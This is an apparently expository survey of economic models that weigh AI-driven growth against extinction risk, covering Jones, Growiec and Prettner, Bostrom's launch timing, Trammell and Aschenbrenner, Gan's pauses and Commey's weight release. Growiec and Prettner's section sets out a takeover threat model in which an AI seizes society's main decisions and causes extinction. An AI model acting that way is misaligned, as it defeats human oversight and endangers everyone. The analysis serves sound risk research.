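Advanced AI might make people far richer, but it might also kill everyone. Several economists have modelled a single planner who decides, on everyone's behalf, how much extinction risk to accept in return for faster growth. Their models follow the full-cost treatment because they multiply all of society's future welfare, not only AI's benefits, by the chance of survival. The risk the planner should accept still ranges from a one-in-three chance of extinction to almost none. Most of this range comes from different assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer and how much better it is to be alive than dead.

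### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% for every year it runs, but also carries a constant yearly hazard of human extinction. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. Expected welfare is

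e^(−hT) × N × u(c) / ρ

where h is the hazard, N the number of people, ρ the discount rate and u(c) the yearly welfare each person gets after T years' worth of growth. The planner should keep the AI running as long as

h × v < g

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. N and ρ cancel out, because everyone in every future year shares both the gain and the danger. In this model it therefore makes no difference how many later generations the planner counts.

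Jones sets v at 6. If the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. With a hazard of 1%, the first year of AI has an expected cost of 6% of a year's consumption and a benefit of 10%, so the planner goes ahead. With a hazard of 2%, the expected cost rises to 12%, so the planner never starts. Jones made up both hazards for illustration.

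Applying the chance of survival only to AI's own benefits can make a harmful plan look best. With a 2% hazard and an elasticity of marginal utility of 1, the plan that would look best is to run the AI for 50 years and accept a 63% chance of extinction. An analyst who also counted the welfare people already have would find that this plan lowers expected welfare by about a third.

If the hazard is 1%, the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the elasticity:

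| Elasticity of marginal utility | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the hazard changes the best plan from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all, and nobody can estimate the hazard to within a factor of two.

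### Why extra consumption justifies so little risk

At an elasticity of 2, each person's yearly welfare under Jones's numbers is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 at today's average American consumption. Welfare is now 6. Doubling consumption would raise it to 6.5 and a tenfold increase would raise it to 6.9, but no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. Death would reduce it to 0. The planner would therefore accept at most a 1-in-7 risk of extinction for a chance at unlimited wealth, if the alternative were today's living standards forever. At an elasticity of 1, welfare has no ceiling because every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

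Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-off risk that society takes when it adopts AI. If people survive, growth rises from 2% a year to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. The highest risk worth taking is:

| Elasticity | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
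|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At an elasticity of 2, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption is 7.1%. It would be 1 in 7 (about 14%) if people did not also grow richer without AI. At an elasticity of 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that many economists prefer higher elasticities.

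### AI that lengthens lives

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because extra years of life, unlike extra wealth, don't have diminishing returns. A second century of life can be as good as the first.

The size of the effect comes from the discount rate. Jones's planner discounts welfare at the rate of pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate, which comes to 2% a year without AI. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5% and makes a constant stream of welfare worth a third more. For that gain alone, the planner would accept a 25% risk of extinction.

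Jones avoids the mistake of discounting society's future at individual death rates by subtracting the birth rate. But the model holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. A planner who counts all generations would then be risking extinction for a larger population. If births fell enough to offset the lower death rate, the population would be no larger and this gain would disappear. People alive today would benefit either way. A selfish person with a pure time preference of 1% and a death rate of 1% would also accept a 25% risk of extinction to halve that death rate, so the argument is more secure on a person-affecting standard than on an impersonal one.

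The extra people also explain why Jones's planner would accept a 91% risk of extinction for infinite consumption and longer lives, even at an elasticity of 3, when the discount rate is only 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. If AI did not lengthen lives, lowering the discount rate would instead reduce the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. Jones shows that longer lives can matter this much even if the population does not grow forever. If the number of births is fixed and nobody discounts the future, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, which would justify a risk of up to 50%.

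### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will build advanced AI and asks what it should pay to reduce the danger. Leigh cited this model in the lecture on human extinction. Jones compares the problem to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

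The pandemic is only a benchmark, and Jones doubts that 4% was the right amount. The model's main input is again the $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person.

In the model, people give up part of their income for about ten years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. They maximise

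u(c) + (1 − risk) × value of the remaining future

where the risk falls as they spend more. In the baseline case the risk is 1% without any spending, and half of it is unavoidable. A full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, leaving 0.75%. The elasticity is 2, and later generations count for nothing. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67%.

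Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, including risks between zero and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In another 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best share would fall to zero if the risk were 0.1% or if spending were only a fifth as effective. Giving weight to one future population as large as the present one raised the average to 18.4%.

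These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. The cause appears to be a unit error. The model measures spending against a decade's income, but it values a life at 180 years of consumption as if each year were a decade. Correcting this reduces optimal spending in the baseline case to zero, and the 8.1% average would fall too. If the risk is 5% instead of 1%, the corrected calculation gives optimal spending of about 8% of GDP a year.

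The argument for some spending does not depend on this model. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests that $100 billion a year, or about a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify. Over ten years that is about $3,000 per person, so at $10 million per life the spending would need to lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points to break even. Shulman and Thornley assumed a larger reduction from a cheaper package, but nobody has measured what such spending would achieve.

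### A hazard that grows with the economy

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for extinction long after society adopts AI. They divide the danger from an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people into four questions. Does such an AI arrive? Does it take over society's main decisions? Do its goals conflict with human wellbeing? If not at first, will it fail to correct them when circumstances change? If each answer has a 50% chance of being yes, the chance of doom is 19%. They also argue that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Their planner therefore cannot have the fastest growth without accepting the risk of an AI takeover.

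Extinction may follow immediately, if the AI pursues some goal of its own using energy and materials that people need. It may also come later. The AI might stop supplying something essential once technology lets it do so, or start producing something lethal. The side effects of growth might build up, or the AI might stop working and leave people unable to run the economy that keeps them alive.

In their preferred case, growth is 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, pure time preference is 3%, and the elasticity is 1.5. Comparing the whole future with AI to the whole future without it, they find that the planner would accept any one of the following:

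- certain extinction, if it came at least 196 years after the takeover;
- an immediate one-off risk of up to 0.28%;
- a hazard that rises with consumption towards a ceiling, if the ceiling is below about 0.009% a year.

The limits are this low because the growth explosion adds so little welfare that a 0.28% risk of losing everything cancels it out. At a discount rate of 3%, a constant hazard of only 0.008% a year would also cancel it out. Growiec and Prettner also tried a hazard that rises without limit with the logarithm of consumption, which makes extinction certain eventually. The planner would accept this hazard only if its link to consumption was too weak for their numerical method to distinguish from zero. At an elasticity of about 1, the planner would accept a hazard that started at about 0.9% a year and reached 3.5% after a century.

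A higher rate of pure time preference can make the gamble more or less attractive, depending on when the danger arrives. It reduces the weight given to a distant danger, so raising the rate from 1% to 5% brings the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction forward from 613 years away to 118. When the danger is immediate, a higher rate can make the gamble less attractive because the benefits come later. At an elasticity of 1, the same increase lowers the acceptable immediate risk from 69% to 34%.

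At an elasticity of 1.5, however, impatience mostly raises the acceptable immediate risk, from 0.08% at a rate of 0.2% to 0.28% at a rate of 3%. Welfare has a ceiling at this elasticity, and ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it. AI only gets them there sooner, and an impatient planner cares more about reaching it sooner and less about the long future that AI puts at risk.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, at an elasticity of 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, this sacrifice would set living standards back by only about seven years.

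### The value of being alive

Jones sets the welfare of the dead at zero, as do Growiec and Prettner, but they differ greatly on how far above zero the living are. Jones chooses the scale so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, in line with what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner put zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At an elasticity of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption.

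This difference matters more than anything else in their preferred case. If a year of life were worth six years' consumption and their other assumptions stayed the same, the acceptable immediate risk would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. Ordinary risk aversion alone therefore does not explain their very low limit.

Jones's figure is probably too low for extinction, since it comes from small risks to individuals. If v were 12 instead of 6, the planner in Jones's first model would refuse to run the AI even at a hazard of 1% a year. But some catastrophes would leave people alive, such as the mass unemployment and concentration of political power that Lashkari (2025) mentions in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Society would lose less in those cases, so the planner could accept more risk.

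The evidence on elasticity conflicts too. Lashkari points out that the elasticity also determines how quickly the value of a life rises with income. In Jones's model, an elasticity of 2 means that a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a life by about 2.2%. Studies of what people pay for safety find a rise of only 0.5% to 1%, which implies an elasticity between about 0.3 and 0.8. At an elasticity of 0.5, Jones's planner would never switch off the AI with a 1% hazard, even though extinction would eventually become almost certain.

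Growiec and Prettner base their preference for an elasticity above 1 on other studies of individual behaviour. They acknowledge that an elasticity that describes how people spread consumption over their lives may not describe how much extinction risk humanity should accept. None of this evidence covers people 55 times richer than today's Americans, so whether welfare has a ceiling is largely a judgement. The conclusion that a 33% risk could be worth taking depends on welfare having no ceiling.

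### Who gains, who pays and who decides

Counting later generations does not always make the planner more cautious about building AI, because those generations would inherit its benefits as well as its dangers. It more clearly favors spending on safety, since people today pay for that spending and later generations only gain from it.

A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreements among people alive now. At an elasticity of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption. That person would want to run the AI with a 2% hazard for about five years, while the average American would not want to run it at all. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse even a 1% hazard.

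In practice, the decision may fall to a few company bosses and political leaders, who Growiec and Prettner suspect are unusually willing to gamble. Competition adds to the problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. A planner would count both developers' losses from ruin, and so would require a larger prize before deploying AGI than a developer who counts only its own loss. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms race to build AGI even when they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

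### Is a world without AI safe?

All the limits above assume that humanity faces no danger of extinction without AI, or faces the same danger either way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, they argue, further progress can reduce the danger by bringing forward technical solutions and by making society rich enough to pay for more safety. In their model, the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high, so speeding up progress to that rate makes people both richer and safer.

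Even a small existing hazard can change Jones's results. Suppose other dangers give humanity a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, as Stern assumed, and a successful AI would remove them all. At Jones's discount rate, a permanent hazard of that size reduces the value of the future by about 5%. Removing it would therefore raise the acceptable risk for 10% growth from 4.9% to about 9.6%, at an elasticity of 2 and with no change in the death rate.

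Growiec and Prettner accept that AI might reduce other dangers, for example by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament, but say it might instead help someone design a deadly pathogen or make nuclear war more likely. They would add the hazard from other causes to the discount rate only if the decision about AI leaves that hazard unchanged.

The hazard from AI itself may not stay constant either. In Jones's first model, the planner faces the same 1% risk in every year of running the AI, and in the second, the one-off risk is the same whenever society adopts it. Jones notes that if research could make AI safer, it might be best to wait until the risk had fallen as far as it could before applying these limits.

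## How long to delay a risky technology

Delaying a dangerous technology gives researchers time to make it safer, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to any dangers the technology would remove. The best launch date therefore depends on how quickly the benefit and the harm of delay each change.

### A rule for when to launch

The simplest model of this choice comes from Binder in 2021, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises it before developing more detailed ones. Society can launch a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human abilities, at any time t. A safe launch secures the future for good, while a failed launch destroys it. If p is the chance that a launch at time t is safe, and h is the hazard rate while society waits, the chance of a good outcome is

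e^(−ht) × p

Waiting slightly longer changes this chance at the rate e^(−ht) × (p′ − h × p), where p′ is the rate at which p is rising. Society should therefore wait as long as

p′/p > h

Under the model, a planner should keep waiting as long as the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch from waiting longer exceeds the risk of a catastrophe during that extra wait. The value of the future doesn't affect this rule, because a failed launch and a catastrophe during the wait would destroy the same thing. A planner who accepts the model can therefore choose a launch date without deciding how much human survival is worth.

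Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and research lowers that risk continuously at 30% a year. The launch risk after t years is q = 0.2 × e^(−0.3t), and the chance of a safe launch rises at the rate 0.3 × q. The rule then says to launch once the risk has fallen to

q = h / (h + 0.3)

The answer depends heavily on which hazard the planner enters for h:

| Hazard of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch risk to accept | Best delay |
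|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a very old or ill person | 10% | 25% | None |
| Individual death, as Bostrom models it | 2.5% | 7.7% | 3.2 years |
| Human extinction, at Stern's rate | 0.1% | 0.33% | 13.7 years |
| Human extinction from natural causes only | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0004% | 36 years |

Which hazard to count during the delay depends on whose losses matter. Someone who cares only about people now alive should count every death, because those who die while waiting will never benefit from the technology. Only extinction counts if the concern is humanity as a whole, for the same reason that a society's discount rate should not include individual death rates.

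Each standard gives a poor result when judged by the other. A living person has an 85% chance of reaching a safe launch if society launches after 3.2 years, compared with 80% if it launches today and 71% if it waits 13.7 years. Of the 8.2 billion people alive, about 1.2 billion more would miss the benefits with the longer delay than with the shorter one. But the longer delay raises humanity's chance of a safe launch from 92% to 98%.

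Faster safety research does not always justify a longer delay. At the 2.5% hazard, society should launch immediately if the risk falls by 10% a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If the risk falls at a continuous rate of 100% a year, the best delay is 2.1 years, which is shorter than at 30% because most of the risk is soon eliminated.

If safety research stops making progress, the rule implies that society should launch at once, even at a 99% risk of catastrophe, because a hazard that never falls would eventually destroy it anyway. This odd result arises because the model gives no value to the time before the launch. A society with a 0.1% yearly hazard can expect to last a thousand years without the technology, and those years would normally have some value.

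### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom counts life before the launch, but adopts a person-affecting standard and leaves the impersonal one for future work. Bostrom observes that existing people are already going to die, and therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to play is safe.

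In the simplest version, society either launches now or never does. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a failure risk x, launching raises life expectancy if

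(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%. These figures depend on the launch leading to a cure for ageing. If a successful launch extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, with no improvement in quality, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% threshold also assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one today. With a constant yearly risk of death m and pure time preference ρ, the present value of a person's remaining years is 1/(m + ρ). At a 3% rate, it is

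- without superintelligence: 1 / (0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 years
- after a successful launch: 1 / (0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6 years

The threshold is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. Even a guarantee of immortality would raise it only to 45%, because at this discount rate all the years after the first century together count for little. The threshold is about 61% at a rate of 1.5% and 32% at 5%. So a person-affecting standard justifies a 97% risk only if it is combined with little or no time preference.

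Bostrom leaves the risk of death out of the discount rate because "we are modeling mortality risks separately". This is correct, because the launch changes mortality. An analyst who added today's 2.5% death rate to the discount rate for both options would count it twice before the launch and keep applying it afterwards, when the true rate had fallen to 0.07%. Even with no time preference, that mistake would lower the threshold from 97% to 49%. Bostrom instead gives each option its own mortality rate, just as a correct comparison of whole futures gives each option its own extinction hazard.

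When society can also choose the date, Bostrom's formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the launch risk. This assumes that life is equally good before and after. The following delays, in years, come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In each cell, the first figure is for no time preference and the second for a rate of 3%:

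| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / never | 0 / never |
| 1% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 29 | 14 / 76 |
| 10% | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / 2.6 | 9.4 / 11.3 | 13.8 / 15.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 2.6 | 3.9 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 4.6 |

Most of the delays are under 20 years. The long ones occur when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. Time preference lengthens the delay in this version because the main benefit, centuries of extra life, comes later than the danger.

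Time preference can instead shorten the best delay if life after the launch is also better, since an impatient person wants the improvement sooner. Under Bostrom's formulas, this happens once life afterwards is more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r times as good as life now. That threshold is about 1.23 times as good if research lowers the risk by 10% a year, and about 3.4 times as good if research lowers it by 1% a year.

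Bostrom also allows for extra years of life becoming less valuable as people have more of them. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, this lowers the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching from about 72% to 61%. The adjustment is mild, since it still implies that people would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining years, which few probably would. Bostrom bases its size on health research that did not ask people about lives as long as 1,400 years.

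### How many people would die during a delay

Bostrom gets a 2.5% yearly risk of death by dividing 1 by the 40 years people have left on average. This greatly exaggerates how many would die during a short delay. It implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. People can still have 40 years left on average at this lower rate because most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old.

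The difference matters because the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it. At a death rate of 0.76% a year, the best delay in the worked case, a 20% risk that falls by 30% a year, is about seven years instead of 3.2. In Bostrom's undiscounted table, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from eight months to roughly ten years. Launching eventually is still better by the person-affecting standard, but after much longer delays than the published tables give.

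The average also hides large differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old, with a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, would want to wait nearly 15 years in the worked case, even without caring about future generations. Someone with a 10% risk of dying this year would want to launch immediately. Bostrom observes that old, sick or poor people generally have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so a policy that prioritises the worst off should move faster. Giving priority to people who have not yet had a full life, say 70 years, would favour the young and a longer delay. Bostrom rejects that view because restored health could make later years as valuable as earlier ones.

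### Pausing when the system exists

A year of delay may improve safety more at some stages than at others. Bostrom divides the wait into the time before developers can build AGI and any deliberate pause between then and full deployment. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until AGI exists, when they can test the actual system and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom assumes that safety work would then progress very rapidly for weeks or months and fast for about another year, followed by diminishing returns.

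Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years once AGI exists. It can even be best to speed up the earlier stage, to reach the most productive period for safety research sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. If people could not control the system well enough to study it, or if competitors forced an immediate launch, hurrying to build it would bring the danger forward without the safety progress meant to offset it.

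The best length for a pause also depends on the other risks people face while waiting. Waiting would become more dangerous if near-AGI systems made bioweapons or war more likely, and less dangerous if medicine greatly slowed ageing without AGI. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch while facing less risk of death than they would in ten years at present rates.

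A planner who can test the system should let the results determine when to launch, rather than fix a date in advance. In Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. One pass would almost settle whether a system's risk was 1% or 99%, but would barely help distinguish 10% from 20%. Under the best policy, the planner launches sooner after repeated passes and waits longer after failures, but this is useful only if the people in charge act on the results.

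Bostrom does not recommend a particular pause, and lists many ways in which one could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, drive development into secret military projects, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when development resumes. A temporary ban might also become permanent. A leading developer that voluntarily gives up some of its lead by pausing avoids many of these problems, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up, but this also means the pause may be too short.

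### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's choice of standard. Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey tactic", advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. Here the bold claim would be that society should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a standard Bostrom need not accept.

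In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the person-affecting standard is not the one to adopt all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the published delays are too short for anyone who also gives weight to humanity's future. In the worked case, a planner who values that future as much as the combined lives of everyone now alive would wait about 5.4 years instead of 3.2. If humanity's future counts for ten times as much, the best delay is 10.3 years.

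Häggström also argues that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. If people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, Häggström expects most would reject the whole idea rather than name a figure like 95%, 20% or even 1%. Commenters added that existing people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. These are the preferences of people alive today, so even a person-affecting standard could count them.

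Bostrom suggests that concern for others roughly cancels out. Grandparents might accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while grandchildren might want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. But this covers only people who already exist. A wish for humanity to continue favours a longer delay, and no equivalent wish favours a shorter one.

People disagree about how strong that wish is. One commenter cited falling birth rates and how little people sacrifice for the climate as evidence that most care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Another replied that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone alive could still live happily. Both could be right, since people may give future generations much less weight than themselves and still be unwilling to see humanity end. In the calculation with mixed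 weights, even a moderate concern lengthens the delay.

Another difficulty is that Bostrom's calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, since, as he notes, the risk can stand for the expected share of the population killed. Few people would accept a treatment that killed 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. If a lottery chose the victims, each person's prospects would be the same as under a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone, so anyone who rejects the treatment but accepts the launch needs to explain the difference. But an impersonal standard favors the treatment, because it leaves about 250 million people to carry on, while the launch would probably leave nobody.

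Consent is a separate matter. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. In the discussion, Bostrom answered that people can compare the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it, as a patient might study the odds before deciding on surgery. But the surgery comparison supports Häggström, because a surgeon who finds that an operation would raise a patient's life expectancy must still get the patient's consent, and the people who would bear the technology's risk disagree about whether to take it.

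### When slower progress raises the danger

The models so far delay one technology while safety research continues. Slowing all technological progress can have a different effect, because it also slows the arrival of protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a world in which the hazard depends on the current level of technology. The cumulative hazard is then

sum over all technology levels of (hazard at that level × time spent there)

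Faster progress reduces the time spent at every level of technology, including the dangerous ones. Suppose civilisation must pass through a stage with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year, and the stage takes 50 years at the present pace. The chance of catastrophe during the stage is 9.5%. At half the pace, the stage takes 100 years and the chance is 18%. At twice the pace, it takes 25 years and the chance is 4.9%. Faster progress might make the yearly hazard rise sooner, but the total risk would still be lower.

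Stopping altogether would be worst in this model because the hazard would never fall. Returning the world to its 1924 condition might lower the hazard for some years, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people would then have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs again.

Faster progress helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, as it could if richer societies spend more on safety. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulations, with a hazard of about 0.1% today, civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

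Danger that comes from taking new steps does not respond to speed in the same way. If each new technology carries a fixed one-off risk, then developing the same technologies faster or slower leaves the total unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the possibilities with a number ζ, which measures how strongly the yearly hazard responds to the speed of progress. Without any change in safety policy, doubling the speed multiplies the cumulative hazard by

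2^(ζ − 1)

This halves the hazard if ζ is 0, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and doubles it if ζ is 2. The last case could arise if many experiments were harder to handle at once than in sequence. Stopping permanently before a dangerous step would avoid the risk from that step entirely.

A good policy response can make faster progress safer even when ζ is above 1, because a greater yearly danger justifies more protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model may exaggerate this effect. The model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. This is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory needs.

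Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results also require protection to speed up along with the danger. In one counterexample, the hazard is a technology index multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and civilisation has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard rises without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. AI could resemble this case if capabilities advance faster while safety research, laws and institutions keep their old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their conclusions are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and that slowing progress could reduce the total risk if policy failures were severe and lasting enough.

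### How much safety a delay can buy

In Gan's model of a single AI developer, a pause that devotes all computing power to customers adds months of risk from the models already in use without making the next advance safer. A pause reduces total risk only if the developer uses the time for safety research, and Gan emphasises that nobody knows how productive this research is.

A regulator in the model wants to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling. It also wants to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator can allow at most 30 months.

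Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so research would have to halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, for a total of at least 17.2 months. If research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. The lowest productivity at which they might be compatible is 57% of the assumed value, and even then no computing power would be left for development.

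Gan's main proposal is for the developer to do safety research first and then follow the development path it would have taken at full speed. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This plan fulfills both promises if research is about a fifth more productive than the theoretical minimum.

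At that level of productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the assumed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two. If research is as productive as Gan's central assumption, a version of the plan with 7.5 months of initial research reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%.

The 75% risk, the 18 months of development and the year a rival would need to catch up are judgements, not estimates from data, and all come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also chose the central value for the productivity of safety research to fit the group's judgements. The model is therefore better evidence about how the promises constrain each other than about how large the danger is.

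Gan does not put risk and services on a common scale, but the full-cost treatment requires comparing them. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. If this killed everyone, lowering its probability by 67 percentage points would save each living person about 27 expected years of life, far more than 13% of five years of AI services could plausibly be worth. A 12-month delay might also postpone medical advances, but even if a safe launch would have prevented every death from its first day, at most about 0.76% of people would die because of the delay. On those assumptions, the delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

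Research on more advanced models may be more productive, as Bostrom also assumes, which favours a later pause. But a later pause leaves earlier models less protected and cannot undo a breach of the ceiling that has already happened. Gan's model leaves out the race between developers, so the deadline is only a simple substitute for a rival's behaviour.

### Delays that affect only some people

Withholding a technology delays some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy and run them. The AI model can help people attack or defend computer systems. If its developer withholds the weights, a state agency or criminal group might steal them or use a similar model from abroad, while defenders with fewer resources might have to wait longer.

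Commey represents this with a yearly rate at which each group finds a substitute. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so after one year an expected 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the weights at the start would give access to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more to the defenders' abilities than to the sophisticated attackers'.

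The self-caused risk of releasing a model is the harm that people could do only with the model, minus the harm that defenders could prevent only with it. An analyst has to estimate both amounts for each group over time, because assuming a single date on which "the world" gets the technology would hide how they vary.

The result does not show that release is better. Opportunistic attackers get nearly the full benefit of a release because they would not steal a model or build their own, and so have almost no substitutes. A developer also cannot recall weights once they are public, and Commey counts any lasting harm from this as a separate, one-off loss. If losing control of the weights could contribute to extinction, the full cost of that loss could outweigh any advantage to defenders. Commey takes the social cost of catastrophes as an input and doesn't estimate it.

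An intermediate policy gives selected defenders the model before the public. This creates a head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need six months on average, attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, and the public release comes after six months. If both rates are constant, as Commey assumes, a given defender has only about a 52% chance of being ready in time. Delaying the public release indefinitely would raise that chance only to 68%, because attackers would still sometimes find a substitute first.

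Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, is best under some assumptions. The share of cases in which each policy is best depends strongly on the range of input values Commey allows, so it is not the probability that the policy is right.

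## When the probability itself is unknown

For the dangers that matter most, people often have only a range of probability estimates, and the highest can be a hundred times the lowest. How an analyst should use that range depends first on whether the danger is ongoing or comes from a single step.

### An uncertain hazard rate

Suppose society faces an ongoing extinction hazard that is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year. The average of the two rates is 0.505%, but society's chance of surviving t years is the average of the two survival probabilities:

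½ × e^(−0.0001t) + ½ × e^(−0.01t)

For each period, there is a single constant hazard that would give the same chance:

| Period | Chance of survival | Equivalent constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 68% | 0.39% a year |
| 500 years | 48% | 0.15% a year |
| 1,000 years | 45% | 0.08% a year |

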